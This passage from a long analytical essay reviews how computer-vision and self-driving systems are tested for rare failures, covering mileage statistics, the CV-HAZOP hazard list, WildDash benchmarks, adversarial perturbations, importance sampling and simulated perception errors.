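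A pooled total also hides differences between subgroups, as an average score does. Waymo's miles come from five metropolitan areas, and Phoenix accounts for a third of them. Even if nobody had died in Atlanta, its 8.6 million miles could show only that the death rate there was below about 35 per 100 million miles, roughly thirty times the national human rate. Newer fleets provide less evidence than Waymo's total. *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) reports the company's claim from December 2026 and notes that Tesla didn't say whether supervised miles were included. If all those miles were driverless and free of deaths, they could show only that the death rate was below 30 per 100 million miles.

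All these calculations assume that every mile tests the same system. Koopman's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that every software update or change in the surroundings "potentially invalidates previous experience". Updates may come as often as every week. If the mileage count restarted with each weekly update, Waymo would have about 3.8 million miles per version. That is roughly what RAND's easiest test for injuries requires, and about a seventieth of the requirement for its easiest test for deaths.

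Discarding all mileage from before an update seems too strict, because an update that keeps most of the software probably keeps most of its failures too. But the old miles can't show that the update added no new failures, so the developer needs other evidence for that. Waymo describes its crash data as retrospective and judges readiness by separate methods.

The human baseline also changes over time. The American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Koopman adds that companies have an incentive to pick a flattering baseline.

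### Too many combinations to sample

So far the rare condition has been a single thing with a known frequency. Yuille and Liu (2018) worry more about combinations of conditions in *Deep Nets*, the longer paper behind their essay. If twelve features of a street scene, such as the weather, the time of day, the road surface and the distance to the nearest pedestrian, are each divided into ten levels, there are 10^12 combinations. A computer testing a thousand of them every second would need about 32 years to test them all. In Yuille and Liu's own, much larger example, a graphics program with 13 settings and 1,000 values for each can draw 10^39 different pictures of a single object.

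A model can fail on a combination of things even if each is familiar on its own. Yuille and Liu describe a case in which researchers pasted a guitar into a picture of a monkey in the jungle. The network then mistook the monkey for a person and the guitar for a bird, presumably because people carry guitars more often than monkeys do and birds are more common in jungles than guitars are.

Their doubt in The Gradient about averages over finite datasets seems too strong when the sample is random. A random sample's margin of error depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the number of possible images. Ten thousand scenes drawn at random from the 10^12 would give the average error rate to within about one percentage point. (Few real datasets are random samples of the world, which is a separate problem.) The argument is much stronger for the worst case, since those ten thousand scenes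 cover only one combination in 100 million.

Even then, the number of scenes needed depends on how many features must coincide to cause a failure. If two are enough, 121 well-chosen scenes can include every pair of levels from the twelve features. If three are needed, 1,331 scenes can include every combination of three levels. Methods from experimental design can produce these sets, which grow elevenfold with each further feature that must coincide. All 10^12 scenes are needed only if a failure depends on the exact level of all twelve features. But nobody knows beforehand how many features a dangerous failure will involve.

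Yuille and Liu accept that the explosion doesn't happen everywhere, and give medical imaging as an example because its images vary little. Even there, the chest drains show that a rare subgroup can cause problems. The explosion also matters less when a task has a few known hazards. In stereo vision, for example, testers can use computer graphics to vary shiny and textureless surfaces systematically.

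The most important exception would be a model that generalises across combinations. If it could learn each feature separately and the features didn't interact, it would have 120 levels to learn instead of 10^12 scenes. Yuille and Liu hope compositional models can do this, because they represent an object explicitly as parts and rules for joining them. Such models did well at reading CAPTCHAs, the distorted, overlapping letters that websites use to keep out bots, while ordinary deep networks did much worse. People are further evidence that a system can generalise this way. Yuille and Liu estimate that a person sees about a billion images a year, a tiny fraction of the possible ones, yet people cope with new combinations.

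They doubted in 2018 that the deep networks of the time could do the same. Today's models are far larger, and some probably generalise much better. But Sarridis and colleagues found that models with nearly equal ImageNet accuracy could differ enormously on cars with misleading surroundings, so a good average score doesn't guarantee this kind of generalisation.

### When fixing the known surprises barely helps

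Suppose testers do meet some rare conditions, and the developers fix every failure they find. Whether this makes the system much safer depends on how many other rare conditions there are. Here are two invented worlds in which a car meets a surprise once every 10,000 miles on average:

| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 10 | 100,000 |
| Each kind occurs once per | 100,000 miles | 1 billion miles |
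| Surprises in the first million miles | about 100 | about 100 |
| Different kinds among them | almost certainly all 10 | about 100 |
| Rate of surprises after fixing those kinds | close to zero | 99.9% of the original rate |

In the world with few kinds of surprise, a million miles of testing are enough to find and fix nearly all of them. In the world with many kinds, developers do just as much work, but the next million miles still produce about 100 surprises, nearly all of them new. Even 100 million miles of testing would reduce the original rate by less than a tenth. Koopman's point about heavy tails is that rare conditions may each be negligible but can be common together. A long list of repaired failures is therefore weak evidence that few remain.

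Repeated surprises help a tester tell which world is the real one. The list of kinds is probably nearly complete if the same surprises keep coming back, but not if almost every surprise is new. The Good–Turing estimate of the rate of surprises of an unseen kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of miles driven. In the world with many kinds, that is about 100 divided by a million, or one per 10,000 miles, which matches the true rate. Someone must still decide what counts as the same kind, since a flooded lane at noon and a flooded lane at night could be one kind or two.

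The table is too pessimistic if fixes generalise. Training on one flooded lane may also help with black ice or spilled oil, and a car that slows down whenever its confidence estimate is low doesn't need a separate fix for each unexpected hazard. Waymo's low rate of injury crashes suggests that something like this works reasonably well on the streets where it operates. That rate is weaker evidence about deaths, which are much rarer, and about places with different weather.

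### Learning from data with almost no failures

Rarity also makes failures harder to fix, because the events that matter most for safety are so scarce that ordinary data contain very little information about them. Henry Liu and Shuo Feng, who study automated driving, call this the curse of rarity.

Developers train a network in many small steps, each using a batch of examples. If each batch has 1,000 random images and a condition appears in one image in a million, about 999 of every 1,000 batches contain no example of it, and the other typically contains one example among 999 ordinary images. What the network learns about the condition therefore depends on the few examples that happen to be drawn. Random sampling also makes the condition's frequency hard to measure. If the true frequency is p, an estimate from n random images has a typical relative error of about 1/√(np). For a one-in-a-million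 condition, that is about 100% with a million images and 10% with 100 million.

Giving the rare images more weight in training increases their influence but adds no information. If a developer has one picture of a flooded lane and counts it a million times, the network may learn to recognise that picture but not other flooded lanes. Sagawa and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem with their photographs of blond men.

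Failures become harder to find as the system improves. A model that fails once in 10,000 images gives developers about 100 failures per million images to learn from, while one that fails once in a million gives them about one. Kalra and Paddock note that the rarity of failures also makes a good vehicle's performance harder to measure in testing. Developers can get more out of the same effort by seeking out or simulating difficult cases. Testers can do the same if they then correct for how rarely those cases occur, a method called importance sampling. Both groups need some idea of which cases are likely to be difficult.

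## Which difficult inputs are realistic enough to test?

A tester can easily make the set of allowed inputs too wide or too narrow. Zendel and colleagues calculated that there are about 10^739,811 possible greyscale pictures of 640 by 480 pixels. Nearly all of them look like static, and we learn nothing about driving when a system fails on static.

The opposite mistake is to test only on pictures that resemble the training pictures. The Cityscapes dataset, for example, has very uniform weather and lighting. In 2018, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues trained a segmentation network on it for *WildDash*. The network's mean intersection over union was 63.8% on Cityscapes' own validation images but 15.4% on dashcam pictures from around the world that the group had chosen for their difficulty.

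### How CV-HAZOP produces its list

CV-HAZOP looks for every point at which an image can lose information about the scene. Zendel's group preferred the chemical industry's HAZOP procedure to two other standard risk-analysis methods because it works even when engineers know little about the system at the start. It also has a fixed set of "guide words" that prompt people to imagine deviations they might otherwise miss.

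The group first modelled how information flows. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, strikes one or more objects and enters a camera, which turns it into data for the algorithm. Each step can reduce or distort the information, and a hazard is any circumstance that causes this. The group divided the flow into seven locations: the light source, the medium, a single object, several objects interacting, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm.

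Each of the seven locations has parameters that describe it, 52 in total. The medium has five: transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties such as polarisation, and particles. The experts combined every parameter with 17 guide words. Seven of these appear in every analysis of this kind: "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than". They added the other ten for space and time, such as "close/remote" and "faster/slower".

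That gives 52 × 17 = 884 combinations. At least three people worked through each location, wrote down what every combination could mean, and compared their answers, which took a year. Some combinations meant nothing, and others had several meanings, so the 884 combinations produced 947 entries. Four of them, slightly simplified, are:

| Location and parameter | Guide word | Meaning | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
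| Light source, intensity | More | The light is stronger than expected | Overexposed objects |
| Single object, texture | No | The object has no texture | No reliable matching points |
| Several objects, reflectance | Close | A reflecting object is closer than expected | The algorithm takes a mirrored scene for a real one |
| Camera electronics, exposure | Less | The exposure is shorter than expected | Loss of detail in dark areas |

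To turn the entry on objects without texture into a test, for example, a tester finds a stereo pair that shows such an object, checks that the dataset includes the true distances to its surface, and outlines the area. The tester then compares the algorithm's errors inside the outline with its errors over the whole image.

### What the hazards did to six algorithms

Six experts went through the list for stereo vision. They judged 552 entries irrelevant, couldn't decide about 106 from the existing images, and kept 289. Then they searched three popular datasets for examples:

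| Dataset | Image pairs | Hazards found | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI | 194 | 76 | 26% |

KITTI, a dataset of road scenes, has more than eight times as many image pairs as Middlebury 2014 but only a third more hazards. All three datasets lack many effects caused by the air, the sensor, or multiple light sources.

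The group ran six stereo algorithms on the images and counted the pixels where the estimate was clearly wrong. In all 18 pairings of an algorithm with a dataset, the error rate was higher in the hazard areas than in the whole image, typically about 1.6 times as high. The ratio ranged from 1.05 to 2.23, but both extremes come from KITTI, where the true distance was missing for more than half the pixels, so I wouldn't put much weight on either. As a control, the group placed boxes the same size as the hazard areas at random positions, and the error rates there were close to those for the whole image.

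The experiment supports the claim that the listed hazards are difficult, but it is much weaker evidence that the list is complete, because the group did not trace the errors outside the outlines to their causes. All six algorithms were also hand-designed, whereas most perception systems today learn from examples.

Two analysts could also read the same generic entry quite differently. In 2017, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues therefore wrote a list for stereo vision alone in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, reducing about 750 generic entries to 117 precise ones. For example, "less" transparency in the medium became fog or haze that reduces visibility with distance. They searched a wider selection of datasets, including computer-animated ones, and found 48 of the 117 hazards. Another 50 appeared in none of the datasets. These missing hazards included a cracked lens and a pair of lenses with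 dirt in different places, which both seem quite plausible for a car in winter, as well as a camera between two parallel mirrors, which a car will seldom encounter.

### WildDash and the cost of a hazard

One example image can show that a hazard makes a model fail, but not how much the hazard lowers its performance in general. The Austrian group built WildDash to measure this drop for road scenes. They took frames from YouTube dashcam videos, using only videos that showed at least one hazard.

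They also merged the checklist entries into ten groups, because real footage didn't contain enough examples of each hazard and because a blurred picture often doesn't show whether movement or poor focus caused the blur. The groups are blur, road coverage (such as snow or leaves), lens distortion, the car's own hood, occlusion, overexposure, underexposure, particles in the air, windscreen interference, and unusual versions of familiar things. Each frame has a severity tag of none, low or high for every group. "High" means the hazard clearly affects large parts of the image, or the appearance of people or vehicles.

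The WildDash website calculates the impact of a hazard from a model's scores on the frames in each severity class:

impact = min(low, high) / max(none, low) − 1

If a model scores 50 on frames without the hazard, 45 on mild cases and 35 on severe ones, the impact is 35/50 − 1 = −30%. The mild cases appear in both halves of the fraction because they are borderline. (The 2018 paper prints the formula with "none" and "high" exchanged, but its results fit the website's version.)

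The formula is biased towards finding harm. The numerator is at most the score for mild cases and the denominator is at least that score, so the impact can never be positive. It is zero only if the scores stay level or rise as the hazard gets worse. If a hazard had no effect and the three scores differed only by chance, with every order equally likely, five of the six possible orders would still give a negative impact.

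This happened in the 2018 results. One network scored 31.0 without blur, 28.6 with mild blur and 32.8 with severe blur. It did best on the blurriest frames, yet the formula gives blur an impact of −8%. The same network's score fell from 32.2 without overexposure to 23.5 with mild overexposure and 17.0 with severe overexposure. That impact of −47% is much more convincing.

*Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Zendel, Schörghuber and colleagues, 2022) addressed part of this problem by adding a significance test to a larger benchmark, WildDash 2. It scored models from 0 to 100% by panoptic quality, which rewards finding the right regions and outlining them well. For a network trained on another collection of street scenes, seven of the ten impacts were significant at the 5% level. The exceptions were distortion, the hood and unusual variations.

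Further training on a mixture that included WildDash 2 frames reduced the impact of covered roads from −46.6% to −21.0% and raised the network's score on the WildDash 2 benchmark from 37.6% to 42.2%. The score on the original collection fell from 35.1% to 34.1%, so a developer who looked only at that collection would have rejected the extra training.

The public results table for WildDash 2 had three entries on 1 April 2026. Some of the figures are:

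| Entry | Score on ordinary tests | Windscreen impact | Particles impact | Underexposure impact | Distortion impact | Score on negative tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seamseg_rvcsubset | 32.4% | −39% | −22% | −24% | 0% | 15.1% |
| seamseg_mvd_ps | 32.1% | −39% | −42% | −28% | 0% | 13.4% |
| EffPS_b1bs4_RVC | 28.2% | −33% | −29% | −20% | −6% | 11.2% |

The first two entries have nearly the same score on ordinary tests, but fog, rain and snow in the air lower the second's score almost twice as much. But only 1.9% of all WildDash 2 frames have severe particles of this kind. If the benchmark has the same share, it has about 15 such frames, so chance may explain some of the difference.

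The table's entries have no dates. According to its changelog, WildDash launched the second version in beta in June 2020, so no entry can be older than that, and two have names that seem to refer to a competition held that year. The table is therefore a poor guide to how today's models cope with a dirty windscreen.

Comparing different scenes is also a problem. Dark frames, for instance, may come from tunnels, which are hard for other reasons too. Kamann and Rother avoided this by damaging copies of the same pictures, but the damage was artificial.

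### When the right response is to report a failure

Software testers distinguish three kinds of test, and Zendel's group applied the distinction to images:

- A positive test is an ordinary case that should cause no trouble.
- A border test lies at the edge of what the system has to handle, but still has a meaningful answer.
- A negative test lies beyond that edge, and the system should report that it cannot interpret the input.

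Negative tests make up 144 of the 776 benchmark frames in WildDash 2. The original WildDash had 15, including an upside-down street scene, a close-up of an anthill, an aquarium, and a black frame with an error message. The black frame is realistic because a faulty camera could well send one, but a car's camera is unlikely to record an aquarium.

A person can still label the road and sky in an upside-down picture of a street, so it would be unfair to score every label as a mistake. WildDash therefore accepts either the correct label for the inverted scene or a report that the pixel is invalid. The 2018 group found that their network relied partly on where things usually appear, and confused road with sky at the top of the inverted picture. The network's confidence was much lower on such frames, so a system could use low confidence as a warning.

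Ordinary scoring discourages models from marking pixels as unknown, because only a guess can earn points. The organisers suggest a crude remedy, which is to mark as unknown every pixel where the network's confidence falls below a threshold. Developers must use the same threshold on all frames, so if they set it very high, the model does well on the negative tests but badly on everything else.

The organisers answer the complaint that these tests are unfair by saying that they want to measure robustness rather than best-case performance. I think that reply is fair when the system being tested is a car, which can slow down or hand over control if it detects that its camera has failed.

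### Rival definitions of a corner case

Engineers disagree about what makes a driving situation a corner case. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, contrast the usual definition by scenario with one that uses the training data. Together with CV-HAZOP, this gives three ways to choose:

- **By scenario:** experts describe unusual or risky situations, such as a pedestrian jumping out from behind a car.
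- **By hazard:** experts list circumstances that remove or distort information on its way to the algorithm.
- **By distance from the training data:** an input is a corner case if the model saw practically nothing like it in training.

Schmidt and colleagues write the last definition as P(x, y) ≈ 0, where P is the distribution of the training data, x is the sensor reading and y is its correct label. The probability may be low because the content is new, such as an unknown object on a familiar street, or because the appearance is new, such as fog over a familiar scene.

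One scenario-based catalogue treats a traffic jam as an anomaly, but Schmidt and colleagues point out that existing systems from BMW and Daimler can take over the driving only in traffic jams. If those systems' networks trained on plenty of jams, a jam is not a corner case by distance from the training data, and an open road might be. Whether a jam is a corner case by hazard depends on the image. Cars that hide one another are an occlusion, but a jam doesn't by itself remove any information.

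An advantage of the distance definition is that it depends on the model's training data rather than on people's idea of what is unusual. It is harder to apply than it looks, because a new photograph almost never matches a training photograph exactly, so somebody has to decide how to measure distance. Schmidt and colleagues compared images by the average activity inside a segmentation network and flagged those far from the training images.

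A large distance by this measure doesn't necessarily mean that an input is dangerous. With Cityscapes as the training data, the detector recognised images from ACDC, a collection of fog, rain, snow and night scenes, with an AUC of 0.999. It did just as well on A2D2, a driving dataset included as an example of a minor change.

Distance was more informative within a single type of change. On versions of Cityscapes with artificial fog, the AUC rose from 0.68 in the lightest fog to 0.985 in the densest, while one network's segmentation score fell from 75.8% to 68.5%. Light fog was hard to detect but had little effect on the segmentation score.

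By this definition, a condition also stops being a corner case once the developer adds enough examples of it to the training data. The model may still fail on it, as Sagawa and colleagues' results for blond men show, so testers would do well to keep the condition on the list even after the model has been trained on it.

Schmidt and colleagues also accept that their definition doesn't cover some dangers. A child hidden behind a parked car isn't in the image, and the right response is to drive slowly near parked cars.

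### The dispute over adversarial perturbations

None of these definitions settles whether to test adversarial perturbations. They hardly ever arise by chance, so how realistic they are depends on whether anyone would bother to make them.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued that most work on defences had little to do with real attackers. Researchers typically assumed that an attacker starts with a given picture and may change its pixels only by imperceptible amounts. Few attackers face that restriction. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over without knowing anything about the network. Someone who wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter can keep trying different pictures until one gets through.

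Gilmer and colleagues also pointed out that an attacker can use an ordinary image that the model already gets wrong. A defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary images makes this easier. They wanted researchers to keep working on the subject, but to state what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and then test a defence against that attacker.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues replied to this kind of criticism in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), giving reasons to study perturbations even without an attacker. If no change within a certain limit can make a model fail, random noise within the same limit can't either. Perturbations also reveal differences between machine and human vision, because people hardly notice changes that completely alter a model's answer. Ian Goodfellow was an author of both papers, so the two positions are evidently compatible.

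Some evidence suggests that the weakness matters in practice. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a road-sign classifier misread it in most frames of a video taken from a moving car. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) linked adversarial perturbations to ordinary noise in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They argued that if a model makes even occasional errors under random noise, we should expect an error very close to the original picture. Methods that improved robustness to one often improved robustness to the other.

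I find Gilmer and colleagues' criticism persuasive as an objection to using perturbations as the main safety test for a car, because a model that resists them can still fail in fog. But the replies show that perturbations are useful for diagnosis. Where a real attacker exists, as with content filters, the tester should allow anything that attacker could do.

### What experts leave off the list

CV-HAZOP defines a hazard as a loss of information, which excludes some of the failures described earlier. A chest drain in an X-ray or a cow beside a city car adds a misleading clue without removing any information. An expert might list an extra object under "as well as", but couldn't know which extra objects matter without examining the training data or the trained model.

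A list of visual hazards would leave out a baby in the road at noon, so a tester would need a list of dangerous scenarios to include that case.

The entries also describe one deviation at a time, so they leave out combinations such as a low sun shining through fog. The 947 entries form about 448,000 pairs, too many for any group of experts to discuss. WildDash tags each frame for all ten groups of hazards, so a tester can look for combinations, but its 776 frames will contain few examples of most combinations.

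A checklist doesn't show how often each hazard occurs or how much harm it could cause. A dataset that covers 70% of the relevant hazards may still miss the ones most likely to kill somebody, so the percentage isn't a safety score. Safety standards address the separate task of weighing the hazards by risk.

The list can grow. It had more than 1,000 entries by the time of Zendel's 2023 doctoral dissertation, *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*. Automated search can add failures that no expert thought of, but someone still has to judge whether the inputs that cause them are realistic.

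### Checking that the images are realistic and the labels correct

Real photographs avoid most doubts about realism, but a collection of them can lack some difficult conditions. The public videos behind WildDash 2 contained no frames with strong lens distortion. The first WildDash distorted some frames artificially, but WildDash 2 did not, to keep the data realistic. Only 0.1% of its frames, or about five out of 5,032, have a high severity tag for distortion. The impact of 0% for two entries in the results table is therefore very weak evidence about wide-angle lenses. Rain was difficult too, because a still picture often shows no drops in the air, or shows them only on the windscreen.

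Artificial images can fill these gaps, and a graphics program knows the correct labels. The tester then has to check that the fog looks like real fog, and that a person could still recognise the object. A label can be perfectly correct for a pedestrian whom nobody could see. (Images that people recognise easily and machines don't are another matter.)

With real images, the conditions that confuse an algorithm can also spoil the reference data. KITTI's true distances came from a laser scanner, which had trouble with reflections, transparent objects and very dark materials. True distances were available for 45.7% of all pixels but only 37.4% of those in the hazard areas. For their 2017 evaluation, Zendel and colleagues removed hazard entries if the true distances were missing, the affected area was too small, or the experts disagreed. This made the scores more reliable but probably also removed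 some of the hardest cases.

ACDC partly solves this problem by including pictures of the same places in good and bad conditions. An annotator who can't make out an object in the fog can look at the clear view. This helps with buildings and road edges, but not with a pedestrian who was there only when the foggy picture was taken. The dataset marks the labels for such regions as uncertain.

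## How can difficult inputs be found before they occur in use?

A tester can learn from a checklist such as CV-HAZOP that strong light can cause trouble, but not how strong it must be, where it must come from, or which models it affects. The tester can find out by searching for the conditions that make one particular model fail. Shu and colleagues compare an ordinary test set to a standardised exam, where everyone gets the same questions, and their own method to an interview, where the examiner asks more about weak answers.

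### Letting a program choose the next test

Their program, the adversarial examiner, tries to measure the softened worst case introduced earlier, which is the mean over objects of the largest loss that any allowed conditions cause. For each object, the program repeats four steps:

1. It picks settings for the camera and the lights.
2. Graphics software renders the object with those settings.
3. The model under test classifies the picture, and the program calculates the loss from the probability that the model gave to the correct label.
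4. The program uses this loss to choose the next settings.

Shu and colleagues defined the conditions by twelve factors. They give no units for brightness or distance.

| Factor | Allowed range |
|---|---|
| Direction of the sun (three angles) | A full circle for each |
| Strength of the sun | 0 to 5 |
| Strength of the lamp | 0.3 to 1 |
| Distance of the lamp | 8 to 20 |
| Position of the lamp (two angles) | 0° to 360° around, −90° to 90° up and down |
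| Distance of the camera | 1 to 5 |
| Position of the camera (two angles) | 0° to 180° around, −90° to 90° up and down |
| Viewing angle of the camera | 0° to 360° |

They assumed that an examiner can't move the sun, so they fixed its three angles at random and let the program control the other nine factors.

They tried two ways of choosing the next settings. The first was reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards by trial and error. A small network chose the nine settings one after another, each from 100 evenly spaced values, which allows 10^18 combinations. The reward was the tested model's loss, so the network became more likely to choose combinations that had produced a high loss.

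The second was Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to all the results so far and uses it to predict the loss at untested settings, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. It next tests the setting where the predicted loss plus a margin for uncertainty is highest. This makes good use of every picture, but each step takes more computation as the number of results grows.

The models under test were two older image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet34. The objects came from ShapeNet, a collection of three-dimensional computer models in 55 classes. From each class, Shu and colleagues took the validation object that the classifier recognised with the highest probability, so the search started from easy objects. This table gives the average probability of the correct label:

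| Classifier and search method | Start | 100 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, reinforcement learning | 63.98% | 65.91% | 18.92% | 2.27% |
| AlexNet, Bayesian optimisation | 60.05% | 43.58% | 29.98% | 25.43% |
| ResNet34, reinforcement learning | 69.03% | 68.58% | 38.86% | 13.13% |
| ResNet34, Bayesian optimisation | 64.19% | 54.89% | 48.07% | 45.55% |

These are probabilities, not accuracies. A classifier that assigns the correct label a probability of 25% can still be right if it assigns every other label a lower one.

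Bayesian optimisation made faster progress at first. Reinforcement learning had achieved almost nothing after 100 steps but was far ahead after 500. The comparison may favour reinforcement learning because it used a batch size of 32. If every step used a full batch, it rendered about 16,000 pictures per object, while Bayesian optimisation rendered about 500.

Shu and colleagues' printed algorithm also doesn't quite match their formula. It averages the loss at the last step, but the formula uses the largest loss at any step. The table seems to follow the algorithm, because AlexNet's figure under reinforcement learning rose slightly in the first 100 steps, which couldn't happen if the table reported the worst result so far. The difference could matter most for Bayesian optimisation, which sometimes tests settings mainly because their outcome is uncertain. If the last step was one of those tests,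 the search had probably already found a worse result than the table shows.

### Are the settings it finds fair?

Shu and colleagues did not have anyone check the final pictures from the search, and some of the allowed ranges look too wide. Half of the camera's vertical range is below the object, which might suit a robot that picks things up but hardly a car.

Unfair settings distort a search far more than an average. If nobody could recognise the object in 1% of the allowed settings, those settings could lower average accuracy by at most one percentage point, but a search for failures would strongly favour them. A simple precaution would be to show a few people the final picture of each of the 55 objects and discard those they can't name.

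Shu and colleagues also trained ResNet34 on fewer pictures of each object. After 200 steps of Bayesian optimisation, the average probability of the correct label was 49.79% for the model trained on ten pictures per object and 10.92% for the model trained on one. They took this to confirm that less training data makes a model more vulnerable. But they don't give the starting figures for these models, and a model trained on one picture per object would presumably do worse under random settings too, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference came from the search.

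### From a list of failures to a failure rate

A search finds failures but does not show how common they are. The lighting that produced AlexNet's 2.27% could be something a camera encounters every evening or never.

Importance sampling solves this by testing difficult cases more often than they occur and then reweighting the results. Let p(x) be the probability of meeting input x in use, and q(x) the probability that the tester picks it. Then

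failure rate ≈ (1/n) × [ w(x1) × fail(x1) + ... + w(xn) × fail(xn) ], where w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

Here n is the number of tests, and fail(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. If the tester picks a case 500 times as often as it occurs in use, each failure on it counts as 1/500 of a failure.

Take the invented model A again. It gets 1% of ordinary images and 60% of flooded lanes wrong, and flooded lanes make up one image in 1,000. A tester who draws 500 ordinary images and 500 flooded lanes can expect 5 failures on the first and 300 on the second. The raw failure rate is 30.5%, which is far too high. The weight of an ordinary image is 0.999/0.5 = 1.998, and that of a flooded lane is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The weighted result is

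(5 × 1.998 + 300 × 0.002) / 1,000 = 1.059%

This is exactly A's true average error. But the test measures that average less precisely than 1,000 random images would, because most of A's errors happen on ordinary road and the tester has looked at only half as many images of it.

Importance sampling helps when the oversampled cases cause most of the failures being counted. Suppose only A's errors in floods, which occur on 0.06% of images, can lead to a crash. A random test of 1,000 images has a 55% chance of containing no such errors, while the weighted test estimates their rate at 0.060%, with a standard error of about 0.003 percentage points. A random test would need about 700,000 images to match that precision.

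The method works only if the tester has some chance of picking every input on which the system can fail. If the test never includes black ice, no weighting can account for the failures it causes. The tester also has to know p(x), which still requires measuring how often floods occur.

### Learning where failures are likely

Importance sampling works well only when the tester has a reasonable guess about which cases are dangerous. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a network to make that guess. They worked with two agents, programs that act in a simulated environment. One had to drive a car around a track without touching the walls, and the other had to keep a human-like body standing.

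The fully trained standing agent typically fell only once in 110,000 runs, and its entire training had taken about 300,000. This was far too few falls to train a predictor, so Uesato and colleagues used the failures of earlier, less capable versions of the same agent. The predictor learned from these to estimate the probability of failure given the starting conditions, such as the shape of the track or the initial pose of the body.

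To search for a failure, the researchers drew many random starting conditions, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. To estimate the failure rate, they drew starting conditions in proportion to their ordinary frequency multiplied by the square root of the predicted risk, then weighted the results to correct for the uneven sampling. They proved that using the square root gives the most precise estimate if the predictions are correct. For example, a condition that always causes failure is a hundred times as risky as one that causes it once in a hundred runs, but the tester should oversample it only ten times as much.

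| Runs needed | Driving | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, at random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate, at random | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows are medians over five versions of each agent. The last two show how many runs gave an estimate within a factor of three of the true rate at least 95% of the time.

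The predictor made finding a failure about 200 times faster for driving and about 3,100 times faster for standing. It made estimating the failure rate only 14 times faster for driving and 34 times faster for standing. A search can end at the first failure of any kind, but an estimate of the rate has to include every kind of failure in the right proportion, so the tester must also test conditions where the predicted risk is fairly low.

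Uesato and colleagues used the estimates to choose among 50 versions of the standing agent, saved at different points in training. In random testing, 36 of them never fell, so the results gave no basis for choosing among those 36. The version chosen using the weighted estimates was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

This approach assumes that the finished agent fails in similar ways to its predecessors. If training has removed the old weaknesses and introduced a new one, the predictor may rate the inputs that trigger it as safe, and with a limited number of runs the estimated failure rate will often be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running a random test and trusting its estimate if it finds several failures, which at most doubles the number of runs.

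### Simulating the errors instead of the images

Neither agent had to interpret photographs. Testing a system that does in simulation requires either realistic images or a method that doesn't need them. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, used a perception error model, which predicts when a detector will miss something, without producing any images. They point out that the simulated detector can use different inputs from the real one, as long as it makes the same mistakes in the same situations.

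Researchers ran a real detector on traffic photographs from the KITTI dataset and recorded which of 37,498 vehicles and other obstacles it found. They then trained a small network to predict whether the detector would find an obstacle, given its type, position and rotation and how much of it was hidden. The predictions were only moderately good, with an AUC of 0.777.

Innes and Ramamoorthy simulated a car driving at 70 km/h, 15 metres behind another car that suddenly stops. The rear car brakes if the detector reports an obstacle within 10 metres. They counted any distance below 2 metres between the cars as a crash.

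A crash is extremely unlikely in such a model because it requires many misses in a row. If a detector misses 1% of the time and must miss in 20 frames in a row, the probability is 0.01^20, or 10^−40. Innes and Ramamoorthy therefore ran ten rounds of 100 simulations, each time shifting the sampling towards the most dangerous runs so far. The sampler learned to keep the detector's normal accuracy at safe distances and to cause misses mainly when the cars were close. For comparison, they tried a crude sampler that made the detector miss half of the time, wherever the cars were.

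| Sampling method | Runs | Crashes | Estimated crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's normal error rates | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Misses half of the time | 100 | 77 | 2.6 × 10^−48 |
| Misses half of the time | 1,000 | 748 | 4.8 × 10^−44 |
| Adaptive | 100 | 52 | 5.0 × 10^−15 |

A sampler can find many failures and still badly underestimate how often they happen. In 100 runs, the crude sampler caused more crashes than the adaptive one, but its estimate was lower by a factor of about 2 × 10^33. Its crashes were extraordinarily unlikely because they included long strings of misses when braking wasn't needed anyway, so they had almost no weight in the estimate. In theory the crude sampler would also reach the right answer, but only after an impractical number of runs.

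Nobody can check the adaptive estimate by ordinary simulation, because producing one crash would take about 200 trillion runs. Two other ways of ranking the runs by danger gave estimates of 6.8 × 10^−15 and 2.0 × 10^−15, which suggests that the sampler works roughly as it should.

It is much harder to believe that a real car would crash so rarely. The error model treats misses in successive frames as independent, given the obstacle's type, position and visibility. In real video, whatever hides a car in one frame usually hides it in the next. If low sun blinded the camera throughout the braking in one run in a million, the crash rate would be about one in a million, or 200 million times the estimate. Innes and Ramamoorthy accept that their error model leaves out weather, time of day and reflections from the road, and say that an industrial project would need a richer set of variables. Their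 experiment is good evidence for the sampling method but very weak evidence about the safety of the braking system.

### Adding cars to recorded scenes

Testers can also avoid a fully artificial picture by starting from a real recording and changing one thing. In *Multi-sensor Fusion Perception Systems*, Gao, Ma and colleagues (2024) built MultiTest, a tool that inserts extra cars into KITTI scenes. It tests systems that combine a camera with lidar, so an inserted car has to appear in the same place in the camera image and the lidar data.

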